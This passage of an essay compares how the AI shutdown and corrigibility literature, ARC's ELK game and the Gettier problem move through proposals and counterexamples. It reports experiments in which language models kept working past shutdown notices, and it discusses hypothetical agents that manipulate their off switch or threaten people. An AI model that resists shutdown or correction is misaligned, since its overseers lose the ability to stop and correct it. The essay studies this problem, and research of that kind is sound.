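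He points to experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable of thirteen language models kept working past a shutdown notice in 88% to 95% of cases. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. In another team's tests of three leading models, a clearer instruction about how to comply eliminated the resistance. These results suggest that requests strongly affect how models behave, though none of the tasks involved a potential catastrophe.

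Carey's sign error is a problem for this reply, because a faulty robot might fully understand the request and still conclude that the risky action was good for the human. Thorstad answers that anyone who argues from the shutdown problem to existential risk has to show that agents will be confused or indifferent enough to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair demand on an argument about likely outcomes, but not on a worst-case counterexample.

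His other objection is that POST makes agents less capable. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 1,000. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 500.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always takes 1,000. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin available at whichever length it chooses. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The objection doesn't show that the agent would resist shutdown, and the agent loses coins because it doesn't value a longer run, which is the point of POST. But the loss can be arbitrarily large.

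Other authors have given up different premises. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), drop the requirement that the agent shouldn't want to be shut down. If their agent escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent might threaten people to make them press the switch, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this a less serious problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from several earlier papers and adds utilities in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, so a shutdown command could take priority over any gain from continuing.

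### How the Gettier problem became general

A much older series of counterexamples in philosophy led to a more general conclusion. Many philosophers analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

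Gettier stated two assumptions in advance: a person can be justified in believing something false, and someone who deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion. Philosophers responded by adding conditions to the analysis or changing what counted as justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* groups the repairs by what they require, such as infallible evidence, the absence of luck, no reliance on false evidence, no fact that would defeat the justification, and an appropriate causal connection.

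Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that no repair of a certain form could work. Let knowledge be true belief plus some condition *X*, which is closely connected to truth but doesn't guarantee it. Her recipe has two steps:

1. Describe a belief that meets *X* but is false through bad luck.
2. Without changing how the belief meets *X*, add an unrelated piece of good luck that makes it true.

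She used it against the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who held that knowledge requires a person's faculties to be working properly in a suitable environment. In her example, Mary has good eyesight and regularly recognizes her husband in his chair in dim light. One evening she mistakes his brother for him and believes that her husband is in the living room. The mistake would ordinarily make her belief false, but her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she can't see him, so it is true.

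Another repair required that no further evidence would undermine the belief. Zagzebski replied that if this condition excludes every false belief, it makes the separate requirement of truth redundant. If it is weaker, the recipe still works. A doctor has excellent evidence that a patient has a certain virus, because he has all its symptoms and a high level of antibodies. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. But the patient has just caught the suspected virus again, too recently to affect the evidence, so the doctor's diagnosis is correct by accident.

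This shows that no repair of that form can work. Zagzebski also described three ways to avoid the problem. A philosopher can make *X* guarantee truth, make justification and truth almost completely independent and accept some lucky beliefs as knowledge, or include luck explicitly in the analysis.

Zagzebski's recipe also requires fewer assumptions than Gettier's did. John Turri contrasts it with another recipe, in which someone deduces a true conclusion from a justified false belief. A philosopher could block that other recipe by rejecting Gettier's assumption about deduction, but Zagzebski's doesn't use that assumption. However, *Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015), a paper in Korean, argues that her recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for constructing a Gettier case. The recipe's conclusion also depends on the judgement that Mary and the doctor don't know, which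 doesn't follow from the two steps.

### Comparing the three cascades

The ELK game, the shutdown literature and the Gettier literature all alternate between proposals and counterexamples, but under different conditions.

| | ELK (planned) | Shutdown (unplanned) | Gettier (unplanned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the counterexample | A breaker working with the builder | Any author, including the proposal's own | Any author |
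| What a proposal must achieve | The same task in every round | Changes from paper to paper | An analysis of knowledge |
| Where to find the assumptions | With each counterexample | In the theorems, or spread across papers | In individual papers |
| Time taken | Nine rounds in one report | Ten months from the off-switch game to Carey, then almost seven years to Thornley's published theorems | Over thirty years from Gettier to Zagzebski |
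| What gets published | Proposals together with their failures | Papers with a result or objection of their own | Repairs, counterexamples and, later, recipes |
| Who can declare an end | ARC | Nobody | Nobody |

The shutdown sequence is particularly hard to judge because the target changes from paper to paper. Soares and colleagues set five conditions, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a robot would leave its switch alone. Carey asked whether a human could get a positive result from a possibly faulty robot. *Human Control* (2023) counts the problem as solved if the human's expected utility isn't negative, and includes any subagents in its definition of shutdown. Thornley's three conditions, which don't mention subagents, require the agent to obey the button, not manipulate it, and otherwise be competent. Thorstad considers only actions that would lead to an existential catastrophe,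 and allows the agent to encourage its own shutdown.

A proposal can therefore solve one author's problem without solving another's. Nobody who replies has to address the example of the construction machinery that refused to stop. But the freedom to change the conditions also has advantages. Goldstein and Robinson could explore shutdown-seeking agents only because nobody required them to meet the third original condition. In a planned game, players who had agreed on the wrong conditions might spend many rounds on them.

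Old counterexamples are also easier to overlook in a literature, because authors choose which ones to discuss, while ARC's builders had to answer all of them. Soares and colleagues had already objected to agents that are uncertain about their utility function. Their example was an AI told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, which might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better while resisting anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch paper compares its approach with utility indifference but doesn't answer this example. Carey later made the underlying problem precise. Thorstad presents CIRL as a standard solution and cites a criticism of it, but doesn't discuss Carey's paper.

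Critics in an unplanned sequence have different interests, which helps them find different weaknesses. Carey looked for programming errors, and Thorstad for unnecessary drawbacks. ARC's breakers had less reason to ask whether the benefits of the worst-case standard outweighed its drawbacks, because the standard was a premise of the game. But no critic in the literature is responsible for attacking a proposal, so a flaw may remain because nobody is interested in it.

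### Sequences that are partly planned

In a short planned sequence, *Corrigibility* proposes a simple combination of utility functions, breaks it, tries indifference, and breaks that too. Carey does the same with patches to a faulty robot. Both papers belong to an unplanned literature, but within each paper the builder and the breaker are the same people.

The later Gettier literature is mixed in another way. Gettier stated his assumptions and built cases around them, but a philosopher with Zagzebski's recipe can produce a counterexample to order. To break Plantinga's definition, for example, she could find a false belief that meets it, then add a lucky accident that makes the belief true. This is deliberate breaking, and a round takes only as long as finding a suitable false belief. Still, no referee requires Plantinga to answer, and another philosopher can reject the verdict and stay in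 the debate. ARC's breaker found a similar recipe in the first three rounds of the ELK game, which was to have the reporter simulate whoever supplied the labels.

Funding can also introduce some planning into a sequence without making it a builder–breaker game. MIRI released the corrigibility paper in October 2014 with the post *New paper* (2014). It later supported Carey's work on the off-switch game, and Soares commented on his drafts. The off-switch researchers had funding from the Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Thornley's theorems grew out of an entry in an alignment research contest. None of these funders controlled the whole sequence, but the shutdown papers were not entirely unplanned.

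In the competition where SIKE failed, NIST set the task and fixed the candidates for each round, but anyone could attack them with any method. Because the candidates were fixed, it was clear which scheme Castryck and Decru had broken. Alignment researchers could similarly publish a fixed proposal with its assumptions, let anyone look for counterexamples, and keep a public list of them. This arrangement would suit a precise proposal such as POST better than one that changes with every objection.

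Planning a sequence matters less than having participants who share a target and must respond to earlier proposals and counterexamples. A literature could adopt both rules late, and a planned sequence could lose them, for instance if its participants kept revising the task to avoid awkward counterexamples.

### What the length of a sequence indicates

A long run of failed proposals is only limited evidence that a problem is hard. If each proposal independently had a 50% chance of surviving, nine in a row would fail only about 0.2% of the time. With a 10% chance, this would happen about 39% of the time. Nine failures are therefore strong evidence that good proposals aren't common, but not that fewer than one in ten would work. They are weaker evidence still if the proposals are variations on one idea.

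The length of a planned sequence also depends partly on whether someone pays for another round. ARC's contest paid for rounds directly, so their number depended on ARC's budget as well as on the difficulty of ELK. A funder with less money might have ended the same search after three rounds, even though the problem would have been just as hard.

In a literature, authors continue the sequence partly because they can publish refutations. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Gettier and Justified True Belief* ranks Gettier's paper, for its length, among the most influential philosophical essays of the twentieth century. An ambitious philosopher could reasonably conclude that a short, clear counterexample was worth looking for. A failed search offers much less to publish. If twenty people try to break a repair and all fail, readers may see nothing, and can't distinguish that repair from one that nobody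 tried to break.

A pause is just as ambiguous. In the years between Carey's paper and Thornley's, researchers may have accepted Carey's objection, lost interest or lacked a new idea. A planned project can record which of these happened and how many attempts it made. Its managers may have reasons to describe a stalled search as progress, but an outsider can at least compare their account with the list of proposals and counterexamples.

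Once someone has found a recipe for counterexamples, extending the sequence adds very little. A hundred more Gettier cases built by Zagzebski's two steps would barely strengthen her argument, because they would all rely on the same gap between justification and truth. The same is true of further shutdown proposals that satisfy all of Thornley's assumptions and give the agent a preference about being shut down. To continue either sequence, an author has to dispute a premise, as Thorstad did with the agent's indifference to tampering.
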